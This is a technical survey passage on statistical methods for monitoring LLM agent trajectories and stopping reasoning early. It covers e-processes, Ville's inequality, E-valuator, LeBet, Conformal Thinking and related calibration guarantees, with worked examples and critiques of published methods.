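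On HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues applied their PAC algorithm to the raw scores from Claude Haiku 3.5, with a target false alarm rate of 40%. The actual rate was only 12%, and power was 36%. Rejecting every trajectory that scored below 0.4 gave a power of 84%, but a false alarm rate of 60%. The judge's written probabilities probably repeat often, so a slightly higher threshold could have rejected many correct trajectories at once.

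A developer can test for adequate power before deployment, but this requires failed calibration trajectories as well as successful ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for models that control robots in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They use Learn then Test to find thresholds that keep the false alarm rate below one limit and the share of failures detected in time above another. A detection counts only if the alarm comes no later than the moment the failure becomes obvious, which annotators marked in each failed run. At a single threshold chosen in advance, at least 59 of 100 failed calibration runs would have to trigger an alarm in time to certify a detection rate of at least 50% with 95% confidence.

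If power is too low, the developer can track something other than the latest score. In the 20-step example, the system could count how many times a trajectory has scored 0.1. The 15th-highest count among 300 correct calibration trajectories would typically be 3, so the system would reject a trajectory at its fourth low score. With the same verifier scores and conformal procedure, the false alarm rate would then be 1.6% and power 99.5%. A count works well here because every low score is equally strong evidence of failure, which is rarely true of a real verifier.

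## Accumulating evidence across steps with e-processes

Some scores are stronger evidence than others, so a monitor has to weigh each one instead of counting the low ones. The likelihood ratio does this by comparing the probability of the scores so far in a wrong trajectory with their probability in a correct one.

### Likelihood ratios as running evidence

Let p₀ be the distribution of scores in wrong trajectories and p₁ the distribution in correct ones. After step t, the evidence that the trajectory is wrong is

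Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

with M₀ = 1 before the first score. In the 20-step example, a wrong trajectory scores 0.1 with probability 45% and a correct one with probability 5%, so each score of 0.1 multiplies the evidence by 9. The other score, 0.633, has probabilities of 55% and 95%, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.58. A trajectory that scores 0.633, 0.1, 0.633 and 0.1 has evidence of 0.58, 5.2, 3.0 and then 27.

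When scores depend on one another, each multiplier compares the probabilities of the new score given all earlier scores. If a verifier tends to repeat its scores, a second low score right after the first adds little evidence.

The whole-history probability of success implies odds of failure equal to the evidence, Mₜ, times the odds of failure before the first step, (1 − p)/p. Dividing by those initial odds leaves Mₜ, which depends only on the scores.

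### Why rejecting at 1/α works

To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the system rejects a trajectory when its evidence first reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% target.

This is because evidence does not grow on average when the trajectory is correct. In the example, the average multiplier for a correct trajectory is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 0.58 = 0.45 + 0.55 = 1. The average is 1 for any pair of distributions, because weighting each ratio p₀/p₁ by p₁ leaves p₀, and the probabilities in p₀ add up to 1. When the trajectory is correct, the evidence is therefore a martingale. Since it also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, statisticians call it a test martingale.

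Now let τ be the step at which the system rejects a correct trajectory, or the last step if it never does. By the optional stopping theorem, the average evidence at τ is still 1. Rejected trajectories have evidence of at least 1/α at that point, and the rest have at least zero, so

1 = E[M_τ] ≥ (1/α) × Pr(the system rejects)

Multiplying both sides by α gives Pr(the system rejects) ≤ α, which is Ville's inequality. The bound is the same for any number of steps, so it also holds for trajectories with no maximum length. The earlier 11% limit for rejecting at a whole-history probability of 0.1 comes from the same inequality with a threshold of 9.

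Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939 as a theorem about a gambler's chance of winning a casino's entire capital. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald built sequential tests on likelihood ratios, but he considered only sampling plans fixed in advance, as Shafer (2023) notes in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*.

The table compares four rules for the 20-step example. The last column gives the step by which the system has rejected half of the wrong trajectories.

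| Reject when | False alarm rate | Power | Median step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A score is 0.1 for the first time | 64% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| Evidence reaches 20 | 2.1% | 98.2% | 4 |
| Evidence exceeds 9 | 4.1% | 99.1% | 4 |
| A score is 0.1 for the fourth time | 1.6% | 99.5% | 8 |

With a threshold of 20, the system rejects a trajectory that has two low scores by step 4, three by step 9, four by step 14 or five by step 19. The evidence against a wrong trajectory typically doubles at each step, so it reaches 20 after a little over four steps.

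The false alarm rate of 2.1% is well below the 5% bound. Ramdas and colleagues identify overshoot as the main source of this gap. Evidence moves in jumps, so it usually exceeds the threshold rather than landing exactly on it. In the example, the correct trajectories that the system rejects have average evidence of 47, compared with a threshold of 20.

A developer who knows the maximum length can use some of this slack by lowering the threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives thresholds below 1/α for a fixed horizon, but the guarantee is lost if monitoring continues past it. With a limit of 20 steps, rejecting when evidence exceeds 9 still meets the 5% target.

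### Betting and log-optimality

We can also think of the evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with one unit and bets at each step that the trajectory is wrong, at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the trajectory is correct, the gambler is unlikely to grow rich with any betting strategy.

Many strategies satisfy Ville's inequality, and they differ in power. In the example, the gambler could bet everything on a score of 0.1, which multiplies the money by 20 if that score occurs and leaves nothing otherwise. This strategy reaches the threshold at the first step for 45% of wrong trajectories. It never detects the other 55%, because the gambler has no money left to bet.

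The likelihood ratio is the strategy with the highest expected log evidence on wrong trajectories. Logarithms suit this problem because evidence multiplies from step to step, so its logarithm adds up. The likelihood ratio is optimal because any strategy with fair bets is itself a likelihood ratio q/p₁ for some distribution q. Its expected log evidence falls short of the true ratio's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p₀ and q, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. Sadhuka and colleagues cite a version of this result that holds at every stopping time.

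Log-optimality concerns how fast evidence grows and does not guarantee the best error rates after a fixed number of steps. In the table, waiting for the fourth low score gives a lower false alarm rate and slightly higher power than a threshold of 20, but it takes twice as long.

### E-processes for more than one kind of correct trajectory

A test martingale requires a known distribution for correct trajectories, while an e-process can cover several possible distributions at once. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, whichever of those distributions is true. It can be built by running a separate bet against each distribution and reporting the smallest result.

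In the variant of the example with two kinds of correct trajectory, 80% never score 0.1 and 20% do so at a quarter of their steps. Against the second kind, a score of 0.1 multiplies the evidence by only 0.45/0.25, or 1.8. If the system takes the smaller of the two bets and rejects when the evidence reaches 20, it rejects at most 5% of either kind, whereas multiplying the original odds rejected 76% of the second kind. However, power falls to about 37%.

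### How E-valuator estimates the evidence

Developers do not know p₀ or p₁. E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, learns their ratio from labelled trajectories. It splits the calibration set in half at random and uses the first half to train one classifier for each step. The classifier for step t is a logistic regression that takes the first t scores and estimates the probability of success, gₜ. E-valuator then converts that probability into evidence:

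Mₜ = [(1 − gₜ) / gₜ] × [p / (1 − p)]

If 60% of trajectories are correct and the classifier gives a history a 30% chance of success, the evidence is (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4), or 3.5.

This calculation also treats a trajectory's length as evidence. The classifier for step t is trained only on trajectories that reached step t, while p comes from all of them. If 60% of wrong trajectories reach step 10 and only 30% of correct ones do, then reaching step 10 doubles the evidence that a trajectory is wrong, whatever its scores. With exact ratios, Ville's inequality would still hold, because we can set a finished trajectory's evidence to zero, and this doesn't affect which trajectories the system rejects. But an unusually long correct trajectory would have evidence against it because of its length alone.

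Ville's inequality no longer applies when the ratios are estimated. Suppose the developer in the 20-step example sees a score of 0.1 at one of 50 steps from correct trajectories and estimates its rate as 2%, when the true rate is 5%. A low score then multiplies the evidence by 22.5, so one at the first step is enough for rejection. The expected evidence for a correct trajectory grows by 66% per step instead of staying at 1, and the false alarm rate is 9.4%.

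E-valuator therefore replaces 1/α with a PAC threshold, which it computes from the highest evidence in each correct trajectory in the second half of the calibration set. The bound on the false alarm rate comes entirely from this step, and e-process theory only gives a reason to expect high power.

### E-valuator compared with four other rules

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. Aviary and OctoTools call tools, and the third agent is Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. They repeated each experiment over 50 random splits, using 20% of the trajectories for calibration and 80% for testing.

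They compared E-valuator with four other methods. The raw verifier rejects a trajectory if its score ever falls below α, and the calibrated verifier applies the same rule to scores calibrated by isotonic regression. The PAC verifier applies a PAC threshold to the raw scores. Randomized Ville uses the same estimated evidence as E-valuator but rejects when it reaches 1/α. At the last step, it multiplies that threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. This increases power and is valid if the ratios are exact.

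The table gives the results on HotpotQA for a target of 40%, which is looser than most developers would accept.

| Method | What it tracks | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Raw verifier | Latest score | 60% | 84% |
| Randomized Ville | Estimated evidence | 41% | 84% |
| PAC verifier | Latest score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | Estimated evidence | 31% | 78% |

On all six datasets, E-valuator kept the false alarm rate below the target, and no other method that did so had higher power. Randomized Ville met its targets on MedQA and GSM8k but exceeded some of them on the other four datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios. On MATH at a target of 50%, the calibrated verifier stopped wrong trajectories sooner than E-valuator did, but its false alarm rate exceeded the target.

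E-valuator has 42 points more power than the PAC verifier on HotpotQA, partly because the PAC verifier's error was far below the allowed level. Choosing at random between the table's two raw-score rules, in the proportion that matches E-valuator's false alarm rate of 31%, would give a power of 55%. Accumulating evidence therefore adds at most 23 points at that false alarm rate, and fewer if an intermediate threshold on the raw score does better than the random mixture.

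E-valuator also stopped wrong trajectories earlier than the PAC verifier on most datasets. On HotpotQA at the 40% target, it took 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for the PAC verifier. On MATH at a 30% target, it took 5.5 steps, while every other method took at least 6.8. Many of the rejections on MATH came right after the first step, when there was only one score and no evidence to accumulate across steps. The first score may mostly reflect how hard the problem is.

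### How much computation it saves

Without a monitor, the agent's accuracy on MATH was 57%. With E-valuator, the agent kept 86% of that accuracy (49%) and used 84% of the tokens. With the raw, calibrated and PAC verifiers, it needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

This is a real advantage over the other verifiers, but the saving is small. Skipping 14% of the problems at random would also keep 86% of the correct answers and would use 86% of the tokens, so E-valuator reduces the tokens spent per correct answer by only about 2%. By the cost condition of Liang and colleagues, the monitor gives a net saving only if running the verifier costs less than about 2% of what running the agent costs. The best result Sadhuka and colleagues report keeps 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one dataset, or about 11% fewer tokens per correct answer.

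### Limits of the experiments

E-valuator needs labelled trajectories both to train the classifiers and to set the threshold. A few hundred were enough on MATH, but with 100, the false alarm rate and power varied more between splits. Using a support vector machine instead of logistic regression as the classifier made little difference.

The labels came from benchmarks with known answers, which many agent tasks lack. The verifiers had AUROCs of 0.70 at best. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are several generations behind current systems, so the power figures are weak evidence of what a strong current judge could achieve. The random splits also guaranteed that calibration and test trajectories came from the same source.

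### An independent comparison

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a separate group (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for accumulated evidence. They compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the raw score, which they calibrated on whole trajectories using conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound. They used MATH problems, a newer process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) and two generators: Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%.

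E-valuator with its PAC threshold had about the same power as the single threshold set by an upper confidence bound. The version that rejects at 1/α had the highest power at strict targets, but on Mistral it exceeded its targets of 5% and 10%. Strict targets depend on the far tail, where estimates of the ratio are least reliable, and Mistral's low success rate left few correct trajectories for estimating it.

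The single thresholds also raised the alarm earlier, after about half of the trajectory, while Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues took the fraction of the trajectory completed at the alarm and averaged it over the wrong trajectories that each method caught, so a method that catches additional, harder cases late can look slower even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

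The verifier's strength is another likely reason. If one low score is almost decisive, combining it with earlier scores adds little. Accumulation helps most when each score is weak evidence, as in the 20-step example, where a threshold on the lowest score had no power.

E-valuator had the highest power on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, where a general safety classifier provided the scores. But the single thresholds had the highest power on FineHarm, another test on harmful content, where the verifier had been fine-tuned to detect harmful tokens.

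The choice of score mattered more than the choice of method. With Mistral and a target near 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong trajectories when they used scores from the process reward model, and about half when they used Mistral's own token probabilities.

### Trajectories that go wrong late

Evidence can fall as well as rise, which is a problem when a trajectory starts well and then fails. In the 20-step example, 14 high scores reduce the evidence to about 0.0005. It would then take five low scores in a row to raise the evidence to 20.

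One remedy from change detection is a CUSUM ("cumulative sum") monitor, which resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Earlier good behaviour then cannot offset later low scores, and in the example two low scores in a row are always enough to reach the threshold. But every reset also gives a correct trajectory a new chance to reach the threshold, which raises the false alarm rate over 20 steps from 2.1% to about 11%. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its CUSUM alarms on healthy runs only, so it needs no labelled failures. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points to e-detectors, which turn test martingales into monitors for a change at an unknown time.

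E-valuator can learn about late failures from its calibration data. If many wrong trajectories look normal until step 15, high scores before then are weak evidence of success, so the true ratio stays closer to 1. A separate classifier for each step can learn this if the calibration set contains enough such failures.

### Betting on simple rules

*Learn then Bet* (LeBet; Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the verifier with rules about observable events. It starts with 5,356 simple conditions, such as whether an agent has repeated a failed action. A search program combines some of them into a monitor that is either on or off at each step. The search looks for a monitor that is on for most of a failed run and for much less of a successful one.

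In the experiment, a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B attempted the 300 software tasks of SWE-bench Lite, and the researchers used 180 of the runs for learning. After step 50, the chosen monitor had been on for at most 68% of the steps so far in 31 of the 34 successful runs, and for at least 88% in 59 of the 146 failed runs. The bet uses the midpoint, 78%, as its reference. Each step multiplies the evidence by about 1.07 if the monitor is on and by about 0.77 if it is off. The system stops a run when the evidence reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps.

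On the 120 test runs, LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, saving 34% of the tokens. It kept 86% of the solved tasks, the same share as E-valuator on MATH, but reduced the tokens per solved task by about 24%. Failed coding runs can continue for hundreds of steps, so stopping them saves many more tokens than stopping a math solution early.

The false alarm rate of 13.6% comes from only 22 successful test runs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 35%. The threshold of 100 does not imply a 1% false alarm rate, because LeBet also allows for successful runs in which the monitor is on more often than the reference. The theorem gives a PAC guarantee without a separate calibration set, provided the learned monitor would change little if a training run were left out. But with 34 successful training runs, the explicit formula for 90% confidence gives a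 limit on the false alarm rate of at least 34%, before any allowance for such changes.

### E-processes without calibration data

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) introduces CES, a method that uses no labelled data. CES runs two bets on a signal from the model's reasoning. The best signal in the paper's tests was stability, the number of times in a row the model has given the same trial answer. One bet grows when stability rises above its recent average, and the system then submits the current answer. The other grows when stability falls, and the system then gives up.

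Both bets satisfy Ville's inequality, but their null hypotheses are about the signal. Under the first null hypothesis, stability does not tend to rise above its recent average. Stability also rises when a model settles on a wrong answer, so the inequality does not limit how often the system submits a wrong answer.

The null hypothesis also describes real reasoning poorly. If it were true, the expected evidence would be at most 1, but Lee and colleagues measured averages between 158 and 1,118 across twelve model-dataset combinations. They prove a weaker bound, α times this average, but even at α = 1% it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

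In Lee and colleagues' measurements at α = 10%, the system submitted a wrong answer early in 36% of the trajectories that would have ended correctly, and at α = 1% it did so in 19%. They acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to the signal, and they recommend adding a calibration step where a strict error limit matters.

CES performed well as a way to save tokens. With both bets active, it reached an average accuracy of 52% using at most 40% of the usual tokens. The calibrated thresholds of Wang, Suresh and colleagues, which used 50 labelled examples for each combination, reached at most 40% accuracy when they could also both submit early and give up. When the systems could only submit early, CES reached 49.1% and the best calibrated threshold reached 48.5%.

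## Stopping reasoning early because the model seems confident

A halting rule stops the reasoning as soon as the score is high enough, then submits the model's current answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B. The model had to find Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. At several points, the researchers copied the unfinished reasoning, ended the copy there and asked for a final answer.

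| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The correct answer is 109, and the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Stopping at 512 tokens would have saved about half of them and still given the correct answer, but if stopped at 256, the model would have answered 112, which is wrong.

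### Grading the answer at the step where the rule stops

Repeated checking causes the same problem for halting as for rejection. If the model never solves a certain kind of question, each wrong trial answer might still have an independent 5% chance of scoring above the threshold. In that case, a rule that checks 20 times submits a wrong answer early on about 64% of these questions.

To measure the error correctly, the developer lets the model finish reasoning on every calibration question and records the score and trial answer at each check. For each candidate threshold, the developer finds the first check where the score reaches it and grades the trial answer from that check. Each question gives one loss per threshold, however many checks it had, so the procedures for a single decision apply. The same recording can be used for every threshold, because asking for a trial answer on a copy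 of the reasoning so far does not change the reasoning that follows.

The loss can be defined in several ways. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions under a halting rule, and we also know what it would have answered with full reasoning.

| Full reasoning | Halting rule | Questions |
|---|---|---:|
| Right | Right | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 28 |
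| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 10 |

The halting rule gives a wrong answer to 43% of the questions. It disagrees with full reasoning on 17%. Dong and colleagues bound a third rate, the lost-correct risk, which is the share of questions that full reasoning gets right and the halting rule gets wrong, here 5%. Accuracy drops by only 3 points, from 60% to 57%, because the rule also gains two questions by stopping before the model abandons a right answer. In general,

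drop in accuracy = lost questions − gained questions ≤ lost questions ≤ disagreements

A bound on disagreement therefore also limits the drop in accuracy, and a developer can calibrate it without knowing any correct answers. But bounding disagreement or lost-correct risk doesn't limit how often the user gets a wrong answer, because both compare the early answer with the one from full reasoning, which can also be wrong.

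Guarantees measured against full reasoning can also be misleading when full reasoning rarely finishes. In Chen and Li's tests with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the untrained Qwen3-8B usually ran out of tokens on DAPO problems, so it answered only 7.6% correctly and 0.4% incorrectly. Forcing it to stop thinking and answer raised these figures to 28.6% and 10.6%. If uninterrupted generation is the standard, a stopping rule can lose at most the 7.6% of questions that the model would have answered correctly, so every rule would meet a 10% limit on lost-correct risk. Yet forcing answers raised selective error, the share of given answers that are wrong, from 5% to 27%.

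### The first guarantees, for skipped layers

Early guarantees for stopping applied to the layers of a neural network, not to steps of reasoning. A language model normally passes each token through all of its layers. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) let the model predict a token from an earlier layer if its confidence there was high enough.

A different token early in a text can change everything after it, so they could not grade each exit separately. Instead, they generated a complete output under each candidate threshold and compared it with the full model's output. They used Learn then Test to choose a threshold with 95% confidence in one of two guarantees. The first limits the average difference between the two texts and needs no reference answers. The second limits how much worse the early output is than the full one, measured against reference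 answers.

The second guarantee allowed much larger savings. On news summaries, an eight-layer model averaged 5.73 layers per token when the difference between the texts had to stay below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the increase in error had to stay below 0.05, it averaged 1.73 layers and ran an estimated 3.5 times faster. Both guarantees are relative to the full model, so a poor summary can meet them if the full model's summary is equally poor.

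### When a higher threshold causes more errors

Schuster and colleagues chose Learn then Test because raising the threshold does not always reduce the error. In one of their examples, raising the threshold brought the summary closer to the full model's but further from the reference.

This can happen even if answers improve on average with every step. Suppose a system checks two kinds of question twice before the reasoning ends. Each entry gives the trial answer and its score.

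| Share of questions | First check | Second check | End |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 20% | Right, 0.80 | Wrong, 0.95 | Right |
| 80% | Wrong, 0.50 | Right, 0.95 | Right |

Accuracy rises from 20% at the first check to 80% at the second and 100% at the end. With a threshold of 0.7, the model stops at the first check on the first kind of question and at the second check on the second kind, and every answer is right. With a threshold of 0.9, it stops at the second check on all the questions, and 20% of the answers are wrong. With a threshold of 0.97, it never stops early, and every answer is right.

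*Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a network's average performance improves from layer to layer and concludes that the error rate must fall steadily as the threshold rises. The example shows that this does not follow, because raising the threshold delays the exit for only some inputs, and the later layer can be worse on those inputs even if it is better on average.

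Their high-confidence guarantee still holds despite this problem if the developer fixes the list of thresholds in advance. The method starts at the most cautious threshold and lowers it as long as an upper confidence bound on the error stays below the limit. This is a form of fixed-sequence testing.

Jazbec and colleagues' conformal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets, is less secure. Conformal risk control normally requires that no individual loss rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, but they require this only of the average loss, which is not enough. Suppose 1,000 thresholds all have a true error rate of 50%, but err on unrelated sets of questions. With ten calibration questions and a 20% target, a threshold qualifies if it makes at most one error. Each has a 1.1% chance of doing so by luck, so at least one almost certainly will, and the system will then be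 wrong half the time. Real networks behave far more smoothly, and the measured error stayed within the limits in Jazbec and colleagues' experiments.

Those experiments showed large savings in computation with small calibration sets. With 100 labelled images and a 5% limit on the drop in accuracy, four image classifiers used on average 61% fewer layers with the conformal threshold and 46% fewer with the 90%-confidence threshold. On the summarization task of Schuster and colleagues, upper confidence bounds saved more computation than the original version of Learn then Test. Since the two searches work the same way, the gain must come mainly from a tighter bound and a different loss. Schuster and colleagues count only the cases in which the early output is worse, while Jazbec and colleagues let cases in which it is better offset those. In the table of 100 questions, the loss would be 5% under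 the first approach and 3% under the second.

### Thought Calibration

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, stopping the reasoning when a probe predicts that the current trial answer matches the one the model would give at the end. The probe is a linear classifier on the model's hidden states, and its output is averaged over ten steps. In one example, Llama 70B first reached the right answer at step 38 of 48, where the probe's output was 0.717. The output fell to 0.479 two steps later, while the model was rechecking its work, and rose to 0.985 at step 41, when the model confirmed the answer.

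The intended guarantee covers agreement between the early answer and the one the model would give after full reasoning. Wu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the trial answer was correct, but they point out that there may be no threshold that controls the risk of a wrong answer. For some questions, the right answer never appears in the reasoning, so the error can exceed the limit even if the rule never stops early. Agreement avoids this problem because there is no disagreement when the model reasons to the end. It also allows the rule to stop early when the model has settled on a wrong answer, which saves tokens but returns that wrong answer.

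Wu and colleagues misstate how Learn then Test selects a threshold. A threshold is valid only if the data reject the null hypothesis that its risk is too high, but they write that the valid thresholds are those for which they "fail to reject" it. Under that rule, a calibration set too small to reject any null hypothesis would make every threshold valid. But the procedure they list is correct. It starts with the highest threshold, moves down as long as the test rejects the null, and returns the last threshold that passed. The wording and the procedure are the same in the first version, from May 2025, and the version published that November.

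A second problem affects the guarantee itself. The p-value comes from the binomial distribution, which is exact for losses of 0 or 1, but the loss here is the probe's error, which can take any value in between. If the probe gives a 0.9 chance of agreement, the loss is 0.1 if the answers agree and 0.9 if they differ.

This can fail, for example, with a 10% limit, δ = 5% and 29 calibration questions. If every loss is 0 or 1, a threshold passes only if it makes no errors on those questions, and an unsafe threshold does so less than 5% of the time. But if the loss is 0.99 on slightly more than 10.1% of questions and zero on the rest, the average loss is just above 10%, so the threshold is unsafe. The binomial formula treats a single loss of 0.99 as zero errors because it is less than one full error, so this threshold passes about 19% of the time. With the 450 calibration questions that Wu and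 colleagues used, the effect would usually be small, partly because fractional losses vary less than 0-or-1 losses with the same average.

The fractional loss also changes what the bound means. When the rule stops early at a threshold of 0.8, every changed answer has a loss of at least 0.8. An average loss of 10% therefore allows up to 12.5% of the answers to change. Setting the loss to 1 when the answer at the stopping step differs from the final one, and 0 otherwise, fixes both problems.

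The published procedure also uses one number, ε, for both the error limit and the significance level. The target is at most 5% error with 95% confidence when ε = 5%, but at most 30% error with only 70% confidence when ε = 30%.

For the main test, Wu and colleagues divided 1,000 difficult math and science questions into 500 for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. The probes cut thinking tokens by more than half on three models, and by up to 60%, with little loss of accuracy. The agreement probe stayed close to its error limit when that limit was below 10%, while the correctness probe was overconfident. These comparisons are rough because there were only 50 test questions. Two errors in 50 would be consistent with a true error rate from 0.5% to 14%.

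### Conformal Thinking

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang et al.) bounds an error rate based on correctness, so calibration requires knowing the right answers. The bound for the upper threshold covers wrong answers submitted early, but not those given after the reasoning runs to the end.

The lower threshold gives up on questions that the model seems unable to solve, and its loss is the share of the remaining steps with a right answer. A fixed lower threshold would miss many hopeless questions, because their confidence often stays low without falling further. Wang and colleagues therefore raise the lower threshold as the reasoning continues:

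lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(w − sB)))

Here w is the number of tokens so far, B is the token budget, l and u are the threshold's lowest and highest values, c controls how steeply it rises, and s is the fraction of the budget at which it is halfway between l and u. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the model's confidence must be above 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000.

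An experiment with Qwen3-8B tested the error bounds on 1,011 questions from the AIME contests, using 40 random splits with 50 questions for validation and the rest for testing. For every target, it compared naive tuning, which requires only that the observed validation error meet the target, with a version that first adds Hoeffding's correction. With naive tuning, the average test error met the target, but many individual splits exceeded it, especially for the lower threshold, which has more parameters to fit. With the correction, the test error stayed consistently below the target.

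The correction is very conservative with only 50 validation questions. At δ = 5%, it adds 17 percentage points to the observed error, so no threshold could qualify for a target below 17%. To certify a 20% limit for the upper threshold, the rule could make at most one error on those questions, whereas an exact binomial test would allow five.

This caution probably hides a gap in the procedure. Hoeffding's correction is valid for one threshold chosen in advance, but the system searches over many thresholds and several kinds of score, then picks the most efficient candidate that passes. Wang and colleagues mention that dividing δ by the number of candidates would account for this search, but they did not do it in their experiments. With 400 candidates, the correction would grow from 17 to 30 points.

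They acknowledge two other assumptions. The first is that the risks change steadily with the threshold settings, which can fail as in the example with two kinds of question. The second comes from tuning the thresholds separately. They set the upper threshold first, then hold it fixed while choosing the lower one. Both steps use the same validation data, so the bound for the lower threshold would be exact only if the upper threshold did not depend on those data. Learn then Test could handle both thresholds together, but they found that the simpler procedure worked as well in practice, though it is less rigorous.

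Wang and colleagues also warn that the lower threshold could break the upper threshold's guarantee by removing more right answers than wrong ones. This warning applies to selective error, the share of early answers that are wrong, which the procedure does not bound. Suppose 100 questions stop at the upper threshold, with 80 right answers and 20 wrong. If a lower threshold removes 40 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones, selective error rises from 20% to 31%. However, the calibrated loss counts wrong early answers as a share of all questions, so it falls as their number drops from 20 to 18. A lower threshold can only remove questions that would otherwise have stopped at the upper one, so it can never raise this loss.

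The two thresholds save tokens on different questions. When three-quarters of the questions were solvable within the budget, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, the model's confidence never reached the upper threshold in many runs, and adding the lower threshold saved many tokens at similar accuracy.

The best score also varied with the model and the target. On AIME with Qwen3-8B, the procedure consistently selected a probe on the model's hidden states. Wang and colleagues trained that probe on AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 and drew their test questions from the 1983 to 2025 contests, so the probe may be less efficient on new questions.

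### Confidence compared with a fixed token budget

A simpler rule stops reasoning on every question after the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues compared such fixed budgets with a learned rule, using Learn then Test to hold both to the same limit on lost-correct risk. The learned rule is a small classifier that uses features of the trial answers to predict whether stopping now would lose a correct answer the model would otherwise reach, rather than whether the trial answer is right. If the model will never solve a question, stopping loses nothing, so the rule can stop at once.

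Across 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. The gap was much larger on some tasks. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K at a 5% limit, the fixed budget saved 33.6% and the learned rule saved 17 points more. On MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice, the learned rule saved 14.3 points less than the fixed budget. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better rule changed with the error limit.

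Part of the reason is that checking uses tokens. In the example about Allen's age, a rule that checks at every point and stops at 768 generates 28 extra tokens for its trial answers, while a fixed budget of 512 generates 5. If the server does not keep the processed text in memory, it must also reprocess the question and all the reasoning so far at every check.

Measuring savings only against full reasoning can therefore make a confidence score look more useful than it is. Dong and colleagues recommend certifying both kinds of rule on calibration data and using whichever uses less compute.

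### Errors concentrated among the earliest stops

A stopping rule can meet a limit on average error even when many of its earliest answers are wrong. Suppose a model stops at the first check on 30 of 100 questions and gets 8 of them wrong, but gets only 1 of the other 70 wrong. The overall error rate is 9%, which meets a 10% limit, but the error rate among the earliest answers is 27%.

*Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. Vicuna-13B, a language model, read each document in ten parts, one at a time, until it was confident enough to answer. It was stopping its reading rather than its reasoning, but the statistics are the same. A single threshold was calibrated on 3,073 questions to keep the lost-correct loss within 10% with 99% confidence.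 It met that limit overall, but the loss tended to exceed 10% among the questions where the model stopped early.

They therefore propose a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lost-correct rate among questions that stop at or before step t must be at most α for every t at once. Every question has stopped by the last step, so the guarantee also covers the overall rate.

A separate threshold for each step makes this easier to achieve, but there are too many combinations to test. Ten steps with 102 options each give about 10²⁰. Ringel and colleagues split the calibration data in two and use the first part to choose one promising set of thresholds. They take the steps in order, giving each the lowest threshold that keeps the observed error among all stops so far at or below α.

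They use the second part to test how many of these thresholds are safe. The rule may at first stop only at the last step, and they then allow it to stop one step earlier at a time. After each change, they run a binomial test for each permitted step on the questions that stop by that step. Every test must pass at level δ, and the procedure ends at the first failure. They don't need to correct for the number of tests, because a set of thresholds that is unsafe at some step can be accepted only if it passes the test for that step.

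This stronger guarantee can require much more reading. On QuALITY, the model read an average of 83% of the document under the rule with this guarantee, compared with 48% under the rule with the average guarantee. Stopping at the first steps is particularly hard to certify because few calibration questions stop there. With α = 10% and δ = 1%, at least 44 calibration questions must stop by the earliest permitted step, even if none of them is lost.

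The delay was smaller on five standard collections of sensor, satellite and similar data, and on two of them the stronger rule stopped earlier. The table shows one collection of each kind.

| Data | Guarantee | Error among earliest 20% of stops | Overall error | Average share of sequence read |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ElectricDevices | Average | 11.7% | 7.9% | 47% |
| ElectricDevices | By stopping time | 3.0% | 7.5% | 55% |
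| Crop | Average | 17.1% | 8.6% | 58% |
| Crop | By stopping time | 5.7% | 7.9% | 45% |

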